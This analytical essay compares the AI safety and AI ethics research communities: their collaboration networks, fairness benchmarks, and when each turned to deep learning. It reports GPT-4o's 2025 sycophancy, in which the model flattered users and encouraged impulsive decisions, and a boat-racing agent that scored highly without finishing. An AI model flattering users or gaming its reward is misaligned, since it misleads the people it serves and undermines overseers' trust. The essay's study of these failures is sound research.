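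In April 2025, preference learning failed in ChatGPT, which 500 million people used every week. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions, behaviour that researchers call sycophancy. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

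OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the problem to several changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, and OpenAI believed the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had limited flattery. The company called this an early assessment and did not report an experiment that removed one change at a time. But the explanation fits what happened in 2019, when GPT-2 learned to copy after labellers rewarded it for copying.

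OpenAI's tests before the release had not caught the problem. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update liked it, probably because it flattered them. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them. Its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but the company had no pre-release test for sycophancy. It promised to add one and to treat sycophancy as a reason to stop a launch.

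Other researchers have since directly tested how sycophancy affects people. Bo and colleagues cite large experiments by Rathje and colleagues (2025) and Cheng and colleagues (2026).

In *Fairness through Difference Awareness*, Wang, Phan and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, again including GPT-4o, for a different fault in late 2024. They thought that fairness research on language models had come to treat any difference between groups as unfair. They found that a model could get a perfect score on 32 of 37 earlier fairness tests by ignoring group membership. But some differences are correct or desirable. For example, American law requires employers to make reasonable allowance for religion, so a shop that bans headwear can refuse to let an applicant wear a baseball cap but may have to allow a hijab.

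Wang and colleagues wrote eight sets of 2,000 multiple-choice questions. In half of each set, the right answer distinguishes between two groups, and in the other half it treats them alike. They calculated two scores, difference awareness and contextual awareness. Suppose a model picks the right group in 600 of the 1,000 questions where the groups differ. Its difference awareness is 600/1,000, or 0.6. If it also wrongly picks a group in 200 of the questions where the groups do not differ, its contextual awareness is 600/(600 + 200), or 0.75. A model that always distinguished between groups could do well on difference awareness but not on contextual awareness.

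GPT-4o and Google's Gemma-2 9b scored nearly perfectly on two popular fairness tests, but rarely reached 0.75 on either of the new measures, difference awareness and contextual awareness. More capable models scored higher on contextual awareness but not on difference awareness. Telling a model to be unbiased usually lowered its difference awareness. For example, one model correctly said that women were overrepresented in a certain occupation, but said they were not when asked to be fair.

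Four of the eight sets concern facts, such as whether a religious group faces persecution in a given country. The other four depend on values, and people will reasonably dispute some of the answers. In one set, the question is whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black Americans to occupations where they are underrepresented, and "yes" counts as correct. Barocas and Selbst had described the same disagreement in discrimination law, over whether to ignore group membership or correct a group's disadvantage. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that users might hold other values, and advised against averaging the eight scores.

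Wang and colleagues also pointed out that prompts in Sheng and colleagues' 2019 test, such as "The woman worked as", do not specify whether the model should describe the world as it is or as it ought to be. They considered such prompts useful for finding places to investigate, but too vague to show whether a model distinguishes between groups when it should.

### How separate the communities are

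The two communities now study the same models but still disagree about priorities. Roytburg and Miller describe two arguments that limit cooperation. One is that work on unlikely catastrophes takes money, talent and attention from people AI is already harming. The other is that ethics researchers' calls for justice or inclusion are often too general for engineers to act on.

Roytburg and Miller measured the separation by who had written papers with whom. They found that 83% of collaborations were between researchers on the same side. If people chose partners regardless of field, this would be about 50%, since the two sides are of similar size. The figures for each side are lower, at 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers', because a collaboration between the two sides counts once in the overall figure but appears in both of the separate ones.

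These numbers allow for only two categories, although about half of the authors with two or more papers had matched keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller presumably assigned each of these authors to one side. So the 83% can hardly mean that four in five collaborations were between people who worked exclusively on safety or exclusively on ethics, which is how they describe it.

The method also creates some of the separation it measures. Roytburg and Miller classified authors by the keywords in their papers. If two people write a paper that matches only safety keywords, that paper moves both of them towards safety, so their collaboration is more likely to count as one within safety. An author with only safety keywords and an author with only ethics keywords cannot have written a paper together, because that paper would have changed the classification of at least one of them. Roytburg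 and Miller compared their results with networks whose labels they had shuffled at random, but shuffling also removes this link between labels and collaborations, so the comparison cannot show how much of the 83% the link produces.

Some of the keywords may have the opposite effect. The safety list includes "testing" and "validation", which could easily appear in a paper about biased hiring software and would make its authors seem to work in both fields.

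Roytburg and Miller also counted the steps between authors. Co-authors are one step apart, and two people who have not written a paper together but share a co-author are two steps apart.

| Pair of authors | Linked within five steps | Linked within seven steps |
|---|---|---|
| Both safety | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Both ethics | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

With shuffled labels, 21.5% of the pairs with one author from each side would have been within five steps, so the real figure shows some separation. But an ethics researcher was more likely to have a short link to a safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. Ethics research seems to consist of many small groups with few links between them rather than a single closed camp.

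The finding that contact between the fields depends on a few people is even weaker. The best-connected 5% of authors were on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics researchers. With the safety and ethics labels shuffled, the figure was 86.4%, so most of this dependence comes from the shape of the network rather than the divide between the fields.

Co-authorship cannot show whether researchers read each other's work, cite it or use its methods, as Roytburg and Miller acknowledge. The InstructGPT team, for example, cited fairness researchers and tested for bias, but a map of co-authors would show no link between them and Bender's group.

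Comparing the content of papers avoids some of these problems. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) asked whether AI safety research was as focused on existential risk as public debate suggested. They searched two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work on 1 November 2023, followed references from 11 influential papers, and narrowed 2,783 results to 383. The largest group dealt with noisy or unusual data, such as wrong labels or corrupted images. The smallest of their eight groups, undesirable behaviour, included the problem of building an agent that accepts correction, which MIRI had worked on in 2014.

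Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh concluded that safety research extends ordinary engineering practice and should welcome people who doubt that AI threatens humanity's survival. Their evidence supports this if AI safety is defined broadly. It is weaker evidence about AI risk researchers as a community. The search terms were words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", and "robust" brings in many engineers who have no connection to that community. The focus on peer-reviewed work also leaves out most of what AI risk researchers write.

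Their later study compared a larger set of safety papers with ethics papers. One of the two researchers read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three risks and three remedies, first from the list for the paper's own field and then from both fields' lists. In the second round, the researcher could, for instance, assign an ethics paper a risk that usually belongs to safety.

Despite their disputes, both fields studied poor benchmarks, models that nobody can interpret, weak governance and malicious use. Their remedies also overlapped, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh found most striking in research on learning people's values and preferences, the subject of Ziegler and colleagues' work on GPT-2. But the fields often had different reasons for studying the same thing. Ethics researchers wanted explanations of a model's decisions so that people could hold someone accountable after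 a failure, while safety researchers wanted them to prevent the failure.

Each community still did some work that the other rarely or never did. Safety researchers almost never involved the people affected by a system in its design, and they did little to understand or reduce bias. Ethics researchers did not study chain-of-thought monitoring, in which a person or program checks the reasoning that a language model writes out before it answers.

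Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also used a program to convert each title and abstract into a list of numbers, much as word2vec does for single words, and compared the lists year by year. The two fields' papers have become more alike, mainly because safety papers have come to resemble ethics papers. The fields may really be converging, since both now write about language models. The papers may also seem more alike because researchers increasingly use AI tools that make everyone's prose sound similar. Sorting the papers by risk and remedy gives better evidence of common ground, although only one person sorted them and nobody checked whether a second reader would have agreed.

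Bo and colleagues surveyed 93 people who work on AI safety or ethics and interviewed 17, mainly to find out what they thought of research with human participants. Most agreed that the field needed more evidence of how AI affects people. Bo and colleagues noted that the kind of training used for InstructGPT uses people as a source of training signals but does not study them. Technical researchers valued studies of people less than others did and worked with other disciplines less often. The true gap may be wider, because Bo and colleagues recruited mostly through a conference meant to bring safety and ethics researchers together.

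## Whether working on deployed systems explains the timing

In 2019 fairness researchers and AI risk researchers were studying the same language model, so it is hard to tell from that year's work which group had turned to deep learning first. Comparing earlier cases makes the order clearer.

Jack Clark and Dario Amodei's blog post about the boat race, *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016), calls the player a reinforcement learning agent but does not say that it was a neural network. It almost certainly was, since OpenAI was training deep networks to play games at the time.

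| Date | Community | Work | System studied | Deployed? | Neural network? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2008 | Fairness | Pedreschi and colleagues | Rules drawn from German Credit | No | No |
| 2012–2014 | Fairness | Sweeney; Datta and colleagues | Google's adverts | Yes | Probably not |
| 2013 | Fairness | Zemel and colleagues | Prototypes learned from benchmark datasets | No | No |
| December 2014 | AI risk | Soares and Fallenstein | Imagined future agents | No | No |
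| November 2015 | Fairness | Edwards and Storkey; Louizos and colleagues | Networks trained on benchmark datasets | No | Yes |
| May 2016 | Fairness | ProPublica | COMPAS | Yes | No |
| June 2016 | AI risk | Amodei and colleagues | None (a plan for experiments) | No | No |
| July 2016 | Fairness | Bolukbasi and colleagues | Word2vec embeddings | Only inside other software | Yes, but shallow |
| December 2016 | AI risk | OpenAI | A boat-racing agent | No | Almost certainly |
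| April–May 2017 | Fairness | Buolamwini and Gebru | Commercial face software | Yes | Yes, in at least two of three products |
| June 2017 | AI risk | Christiano and colleagues | Game players and simulated robots | No | Yes |
| September 2019 | Both | Sheng and colleagues; Ziegler and colleagues | GPT-2 | No | Yes |

The face software is the only entry that was clearly both deployed and a neural network. Buolamwini and Gebru began testing it 17 months after the first fairness papers on deep networks appeared. Until then, fairness researchers had almost always studied deployed systems and deep networks separately. The deployed systems they audited used short or simple formulas, and the deep networks they studied were trained on public datasets.

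### How late each community was

Each community's lag runs from October 2012, when AlexNet won its competition.

| Measure | Fairness researchers | AI risk researchers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First work on machine learning of any kind | 2008, four years before AlexNet | December 2015 or December 2016, three or four years after | Seven or eight years |
| First work on neural networks | November 2015, 37 months after | December 2016 or June 2017, 50 or 56 months after | 13 or 19 months |
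| Neural networks' share of output | At most about 61% of FAccT papers, 2018–2021 | Unknown | Unknown |

The December 2015 date comes from the Future of Humanity Institute, Nick Bostrom's group at Oxford. Amodei and colleagues list among the institute's research a paper on learning the preferences of people who are ignorant or inconsistent. The paper counts as machine learning only if the term is defined broadly. Otherwise, AI risk researchers did no machine learning before the boat race a year later.

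Fairness researchers turned to neural networks 13 months before AI risk researchers if the boat race counts, and 19 months before if only a full study does. Counting "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" would shorten the gap to seven months, but that paper proposed experiments without reporting any. So fairness researchers had a long lead in machine learning generally but a fairly short one in neural networks.

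By 2017, AI risk researchers may even have overtaken fairness researchers in the share of their work on neural networks. OpenAI, which worked almost entirely on deep learning, received about 69% of the money that Open Philanthropy gave to MIRI, university groups and OpenAI that year. In the same period, most fairness experiments still used tabular datasets such as Adult. Funding is only a rough measure of research, though, and OpenAI did much besides safety.

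Counting papers by topic would not settle the matter either, because it would credit AI risk researchers with papers by roboticists who were not concerned with superintelligence. Toner and Acharya identified three groups of papers on reward learning, the subject of Christiano's 2017 study. They knew of individual researchers in this area who were worried about badly specified goals, but thought that much of the work had other aims, such as making robots respond better to individual users.

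### The explanation in four parts

The claim that deployment explains the timing combines four statements:

1. Fairness researchers worked on neural networks before AI risk researchers did.
2. Fairness researchers worked on deployed systems.
3. Those systems used deep learning.
4. AI risk researchers would have turned to deep learning sooner if they had worked on deployed systems too.

The cases support the conclusion that fairness researchers turned to deep learning first, by a little over a year. That conclusion depends on leaving out the deep-learning specialists who studied robustness, which is reasonable, though they could also be included.

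Fairness researchers did work on deployed systems, auditing Google's adverts, COMPAS and face software. But the papers that set the community's dates, in 2008 and 2015, all relied on public datasets, so nothing in them shows that the field worked on deployed systems.

The explanation fails at the claim that the deployed systems used deep learning. COMPAS was a formula with a handful of inputs, and Google's engineers had considered deep learning for search adverts and decided against it. The evidence is weakest for the news sites where Datta and colleagues collected adverts, because Google may have used a different model there. If that model was a deep network, their 2014 audit was the fairness community's first test of one, but the researchers could not have known that, so the network cannot be what drew them to the work.

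No one can observe what AI risk researchers would have done in other circumstances. If they had audited adverts and risk scores between 2012 and 2016, they would have found the same formulas as everyone else. Phones already used deep networks to recognise speech, but speech recognition looked like a poor model of the danger these researchers had in mind. Amodei and colleagues wrote that speech systems typically have limited potential to cause harm because they only produce an output for a person to use.

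One piece of evidence does favour the idea that practical work would have helped. Amodei was the lead author of a 2015 paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech recogniser from the Chinese company Baidu. "Concrete Problems" draws on that experience when it discusses systems that meet conditions unlike their training data. So at least one prominent AI risk researcher found a safety problem by building a practical system. But he could have gained the same experience of training networks on a system with no users.

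A weaker version of the claim is more plausible. Bo and colleagues write that AI ethics gained momentum when deployed systems began to cause visible harm, which is a claim about growth, not about who was first. Deployment could also have had an indirect effect. Automated decisions about loans and jobs gave fairness researchers a reason to define discrimination precisely and to collect datasets for measuring it. Deep-learning specialists could then work on the problem without studying lenders themselves. Edwards and Storkey mention the growing number of automated decisions in their introduction, then turn directly to the definitions and datasets that earlier researchers had produced.

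### Three conditions that "deployed" combines

Calling a system deployed implies that it exists, that researchers can experiment on it, and that it affects people. Superintelligence differs from deployed systems in all three respects, so comparing the two cannot show which difference matters for the timing.

| System | Exists | Outside researchers can experiment on it | Affects people outside the laboratory |
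|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence | No | No | No |
| AlexNet | Yes | Yes, by retraining it from the published description | No |
| Google's adverts, 2012–2014 | Yes | Only by varying inputs and recording adverts | Yes |
| COMPAS | Yes | Only by analysing past scores | Yes |

Both communities first worked on deep networks using systems like AlexNet, which exist and allow experiments but have no outside users. Whether a system affected people had no visible effect on when researchers began working on neural networks, but it greatly affected which questions they asked. For example, ProPublica's reporters probably would not have obtained 18,610 risk scores if judges and jails had not been using them.

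Deployment can even make experiments harder. Sweeney could not find out why Google showed arrest adverts more often for some names, because Google and Instant Checkmate kept the relevant records private. Rudin and colleagues had to infer how COMPAS used age from the lowest scores in the Broward data. Edwards and Storkey could change any part of their networks and retrain them, which nobody outside Northpointe could have done with COMPAS. They ran 100 versions of each method with different settings, then repeated the comparison on five splits of the data.

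The boat race also shows what access makes possible. OpenAI had included the game in an internal benchmark of how well its agents learned to race. The staff had assumed that a high score would mean finishing the course, but an agent scored on average 20% higher than human players without finishing. They found this safety problem during routine work on capabilities, in a system the public never used.

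### Adversarial examples as a check

Researchers did not need deployed systems to find an important fault in neural networks, because they found one before companies put the networks to use. In December 2013, 14 months after AlexNet's win, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) that they could make a network misclassify a photograph by changing its pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice. They called such pictures adversarial examples.

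The method is like training in reverse. Training keeps the pictures fixed and adjusts the network's weights. Szegedy and colleagues kept the weights fixed and adjusted the picture, looking for the smallest change that would produce a chosen wrong label. Their program made this quantity as small as it could:

c × |r| + loss(x + r, l)

Here x is the original picture, with each pixel between 0 and 1, and r is the change. The label l is the wrong answer the researchers want, such as "ostrich", and the loss is high when the network is far from giving that answer. The number c sets how heavily the program penalises a large change. A high c keeps the picture almost untouched but may leave the network's answer unchanged, so the program searches for a value of c at which the answer only just changes.

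They tried this on AlexNet, on a network with about a billion weights trained on 10 million YouTube images, and on several small networks that read handwritten digits. It worked on every picture they tried. One digit network misread only 1.54% of new digits, but changing its training digits by an average of 0.065 per pixel made it misread all of them. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel, a larger change, caused no errors. The errors therefore came from changes in particular directions, which random testing would almost never find.

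All of these were research models, and the fault was plainly relevant to safety. The small networks also needed little computing power. One had two intermediate layers of 100 units, or about 90,000 weights, and could be trained on an ordinary computer. Researchers at MIRI could have run the same experiment in 2013.

The method required access to the network's weights, because the computer has to trace the error back through the network to find which pixels to change. It therefore couldn't be applied directly to a network that a company kept secret. But Szegedy and colleagues found that some adversarial examples also fooled other networks. Of the digits they altered to fool a network with 200 units in each intermediate layer, 20.3% also fooled the one with 100. So researchers could learn something about systems they had no access to by experimenting on a research model.

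Simple classifiers also had this fault. Szegedy and colleagues could fool a single-layer digit reader, a larger version of the lender's formula, with changes of about 0.06 per pixel. A year later, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy argued in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that deep networks, too, can be fooled mainly because they behave linearly, meaning that they largely add up weighted inputs.

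In an invented example, a classifier multiplies each of a picture's 784 pixel values by a weight of 0.05 or −0.05 and adds the results. It gives one picture a score of 1, which corresponds to a probability of 73%. Lowering every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.06 and raising the others by 0.06 reduces the score by 784 × 0.05 × 0.06 = 2.35, to −1.35, a probability of 21%. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically move the score by less than 0.1. The lender's formula has only two inputs, too few for tiny changes to add up in this way.

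The discovery is good evidence that researchers could study faults in neural networks without deployed systems, but weaker evidence about what would have drawn AI risk researchers to such work. Christian Szegedy and his co-authors were deep-learning specialists at Google, Facebook and two universities, and one of them, Ilya Sutskever, had helped to build AlexNet. They needed no special reason to examine neural networks in 2013. Visible harm from a deployed system might have given people outside the field a reason to do so. The opportunity to study these faults was clearly not enough by itself, since Toner and Acharya found that research on robustness grew only slowly from 2015.

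### Other explanations

If deployment does not explain the timing, something else presumably changed at the right time or differed between the two communities. Six possibilities have some supporting evidence.

The law and public policy created much more demand for fairness research than for research on superintelligence. Pedreschi and colleagues placed their 2008 work in the context of civil rights law. Hardt and Barocas presented their 2014 workshop as an answer to the White House review of big data. Edwards and Storkey began their paper by noting that a lender or employer may be legally required not to favour a group. This demand is probably the best explanation for fairness researchers' lead of seven or eight years over AI risk researchers in machine learning of any kind. But discrimination law had been in force for decades before AlexNet, and it applies in the same way to a neural network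 and to a formula with three weights, so it gave fairness researchers no reason to move to deep networks in 2015.

The European Union's 2016 data protection law may have encouraged research on interpreting machine-learning models, but it came too late to explain the fairness papers of November 2015. Toner and Acharya found that the EU was a close second to the United States in interpretability research, though not in research on robustness. They suggested that the law might be a cause, since some of its provisions refer to a right to an explanation.

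Another possibility, which fits both communities, is that the timing depended on when people with the right training became interested. Zemel and Welling, who helped write one of the November 2015 papers, were established machine-learning researchers. The AI risk studies of 2016 and 2017 came from OpenAI and DeepMind, while MIRI's agenda came from people who worked on logic and decision theory.

Researchers' training cannot be the whole explanation. Zemel's group had the skills to use deep learning in 2013 but chose a prototype-based model instead. Hanna Wallach, a machine-learning researcher at Microsoft, spoke at the first FAT/ML workshop about working with social scientists.

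Better tools may explain some of the delay between 2013 and 2015. The method that inspired Edwards and Storkey's adversary appeared only in 2015, and the variational autoencoder was also recent. But Edwards and Storkey traced the general idea back to a 1991 paper by Jürgen Schmidhuber, so a determined researcher could have tried something similar much earlier.

Tools mattered on the AI risk side too. Christiano and colleagues trained their Atari players with an algorithm from 2016 and took their robotics tasks from a collection that OpenAI released the same year. The same study would have been difficult to do much sooner. But by 2012, Riad Akrour and colleagues had trained agents from human preferences on smaller tasks, with about four quantities to control instead of the dozens in some of the 2017 tasks. An AI risk researcher who wanted to study how machines learn what people want could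 have started with smaller tasks like these, without a deep network.

MIRI's theory of ideal agents could also have delayed the field because it gave deep-learning specialists little to measure. Edwards and Storkey inherited a score, public datasets and an existing method to beat. A specialist who read MIRI's agenda in 2014 would have found questions about self-reference and logical uncertainty, but no dataset or score. Toner and Acharya describe "Concrete Problems" as an attempt to turn philosophical concerns into technical problems that AI researchers could work on, and experiments followed within a year.

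But people who work on a theory of ideal agents can also train networks. Shane Legg wrote his doctoral thesis on such a theory in 2008, co-founded DeepMind two years later and co-wrote a paper with Christiano in 2017. Parts of MIRI's theory were also fairly easy to turn into experiments once somebody tried. In 2017, for example, DeepMind built small simulated worlds to test whether agents let people interrupt them. The obstacle seems to have been MIRI researchers' preference for theory more than anything in the theory itself.

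Expectations about how advanced AI would arrive changed close to when AI risk researchers turned to deep learning, and MIRI explained how this affected its research. In May 2016, two months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, MIRI (2016) wrote that its general agenda was "agnostic" about whether advanced AI would resemble current machine learning, but gave recent progress in deep learning as its reason for starting a new line of research. In July MIRI announced that the new work would take about half of its researchers' time. Jessica Taylor, who led it, went further in a MIRI talk that year, *Using Machine Learning to Address AI Risk*, assuming that future systems would probably still rely heavily on something like deep learning and that general AI was likely within a couple of decades.

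This is the most direct evidence for any of the six explanations, because the researchers named the cause themselves, but it has two weaknesses. First, the change in expectations led MIRI to write an agenda but was not enough to make it train a network. Second, people who were truly agnostic before 2016 would have had reason to put some effort into neural networks as one of several possible routes, and MIRI put none into them in its 2014 agenda. MIRI may not have been truly agnostic, since its best-known writer had publicly mocked neural networks.

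Expectations about the route to advanced AI also explain only the AI risk researchers' timing. Fairness researchers did not need a view about that route, and they still took three years to turn to deep networks.

Finally, the lack of a superintelligence to study cannot explain when AI risk researchers turned to deep learning, because none existed in 2017 either, when they were training networks. Soares and Fallenstein did give the lack of working designs as one reason for starting with theory.

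The stand-ins had improved. An agent that learns Atari games from the screen is a better model of a goal-seeking system than anything available in 2012. The LessWrong reader who doubted that a theory of safety could come first added, in a comment on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, that an agenda might need revising if it did not at least include monitoring how capabilities were developing.

More than one of these explanations can be true, and some of them probably reinforced each other. Someone trained in deep learning was more likely to expect it to lead to advanced AI, and someone who expected that had more reason to get the training.

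### The limits of comparing two communities

Which field came first can depend on who counts as a member. Edwards and Storkey were machine-learning researchers who also used their method to remove printed text from photographs. Louizos and colleagues tested theirs on Amazon product reviews as well as on credit and income data. If these papers count as fairness research because of their subject, Szegedy's paper arguably counts as AI safety research for the same reason, which would put AI safety 23 months ahead.

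One reply is that Zemel and Swersky had already published on fairness in 2013, so at least one of the November 2015 papers came partly from inside the fairness community. None of the adversarial-example researchers had a similar history with AI risk. The date for fairness research therefore holds under both a strict and a loose definition of membership, unlike the date for AI risk research.

*Whose Safety?* (2026), a study of AI research papers, puts work on reliability and explanation in a separate category because researchers in both fields claim it. Older safety agendas included robustness, for example, while explaining decisions to the people they affect is a concern of ethics. Under that scheme, adversarial examples belong to neither community, and the gap stays at 13 or 19 months.

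Some people moved between the groups. Harrison Edwards later worked at OpenAI. In 2016, Amodei and colleagues thanked Ian Goodfellow and Ilya Sutskever, who had both worked on adversarial examples, for comments or discussions. For a later period, Roytburg and Miller found keywords from both fields in the work of 18.3% of 20,690 authors, but in only 9.5% of papers. The two communities may have shared fewer people in 2015, but they were never fully separate, so when one turned to deep learning could have influenced when the other did.

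The cases are also well-known works rather than a random sample, with four groups from fairness research and two from AI risk research. A more thorough search could only move a first date earlier, and might do so more for AI risk research, since many of its early writings are forum posts and technical reports that are easy to miss.

The size of a community also affects the timing, for a similar reason. If every researcher has the same small chance each month of writing a first paper on neural networks, a community with twice as many people will on average get its first paper in half the time. If one group took 30 months and the other took 60, the only difference could be that the first group was larger. Nobody has good figures for the size of either community in 2015.

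Even if the two communities were equally likely to turn to deep learning, luck could produce a gap like the one observed. If each community's first paper had the same chance of appearing in any given month, with an average wait of 40 months, the chance that the two papers would be at least g months apart would be e^(−g/40), or 72% for a gap of 13 months and 62% for a gap of 19. But the monthly chance of a first paper rose every year as deep learning spread, which would tend to bring the two dates closer together, so luck is a somewhat poorer explanation than these figures suggest.
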